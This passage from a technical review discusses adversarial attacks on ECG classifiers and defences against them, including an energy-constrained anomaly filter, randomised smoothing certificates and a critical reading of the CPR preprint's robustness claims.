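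In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) measured how much energy the filter system uses on a microcontroller. With a small classifier, the system improved outcomes by 15.0 to 19.4 points and used an estimated 1.9 to 7.0 millijoules per recording. Running a classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off, a common way to estimate uncertainty, took 52.5 millijoules. The researchers chose each method's rejection threshold after seeing the test results, so a real device would probably do somewhat worse.

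Noise and unfamiliar diseases are not deliberate attacks, and a good score on them doesn't carry over. An adversarial example stays close to an acceptable recording, so it may get an acceptable anomaly score as well. If it doesn't, an attacker who knows the filter can include it in the search and maximise

L(f(x_adv), y) − μ · ‖φ(x_adv) − c‖²

where μ sets how much effort goes into passing the filter. The filter still makes the attacker's task harder, because one perturbation now has to satisfy two networks. How much harder is a question for an experiment with this loss.

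### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size will change the label. The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, so hidden gradients can't make it look stronger than it is. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version in 2019.

The defender makes many copies of a recording, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of each copy, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. Let p be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy this label. If p is above one half, the label can't change for any perturbation with an L2 size below

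R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The noisy copies form a round cloud centred on the recording. For a given fraction p of copies on the correct side of the decision boundary, the attacker needs the smallest move when the boundary is flat. The recording is then σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. Moving it straight towards the boundary by that distance puts half the copies on the wrong side, which ties the vote.

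With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, the certified radius R is 0.128. Spread evenly over a 9,000-value recording, this allows a change of only 0.128/√9000 = 0.00135 per value. By comparison, Lam and colleagues' attack ended at an average distance of 10.86, on recordings with a standard deviation of 1. Certifying that distance at p = 0.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 8.5, more than eight times the recording's own.

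The defender also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If all 100 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.15 when σ is 0.1. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 0.32, roughly double for a hundred times the computation. That is a lot of computation for a wearable monitor, though a hospital server analysing stored recordings could handle more.

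The guarantee is only that the vote will give the same label for any perturbation within the certified radius, and that label may be wrong. A smoothed network may also resist attacks well beyond this radius, but researchers can find that out only by attacking it.

### Several defences against one attack

Jia and Liao's December 2025 preprint *CPR* compared several defences on PTB-XL using the same 18-layer residual network and SAP. Their own method, causal physiological representation learning (CPR), uses one encoder for the P, QRS and T waves and another for the background. A decoder rebuilds the recording from both, and a mask marks where the waves are. Training also swaps backgrounds between recordings and requires the wave encoder's output to stay the same.

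Under SAP, the F1 score was 0.532 for the undefended network and 0.384 with denoising. Jia and Liao suggest that the denoiser leaves smooth adversarial patterns in place, but this doesn't explain why denoising did worse than no defence. Perhaps a classifier trained on denoised signals relies more on slow patterns, which SAP can easily change. Median smoothing, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours, scored 0.541, but the difference from the undefended network is well within the variation between runs.

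Randomised smoothing and CPR both scored 0.632, and adversarial training scored 0.712. Jia and Liao call the adversarial training result an "oracle" because that network was trained on SAP, the same attack they used in the test. This result shows how much protection is possible when the defender guesses the attack correctly. CPR was not trained on SAP, and it needs only one pass through the network, while randomised smoothing needs many.

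The preprint claims that CPR matches the "certified robustness" of randomised smoothing, but its table contains measured F1 scores and no certificates. Equal scores against one attack don't give CPR a guarantee. Jia and Liao offer a proof that the wave encoder ignores changes outside the mask, but they wrongly assume that the encoder gets no training signal from background values because the loss ignores errors in the background. Those values can still affect how well the decoder rebuilds the waves, so the encoder may learn to use them. Even a correct proof wouldn't cover changes to the waves themselves.

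CPR is also sensitive to its settings. Without the requirement that the wave encoder's output stay the same when backgrounds are swapped, the F1 score under attack was 0.273, about half that of the undefended network. The preprint is short and careless in places. For example, its reference list gives the wrong title and venue for Han and colleagues' paper on SAP.

Jia and Liao also don't explain how they ran SAP against each defence. This matters most for randomised smoothing, where the gradient from a single noisy copy is a poor guide to the majority vote. A proper attack would average the gradient over many copies at every step, which might lower the smoothed network's score below 0.632.
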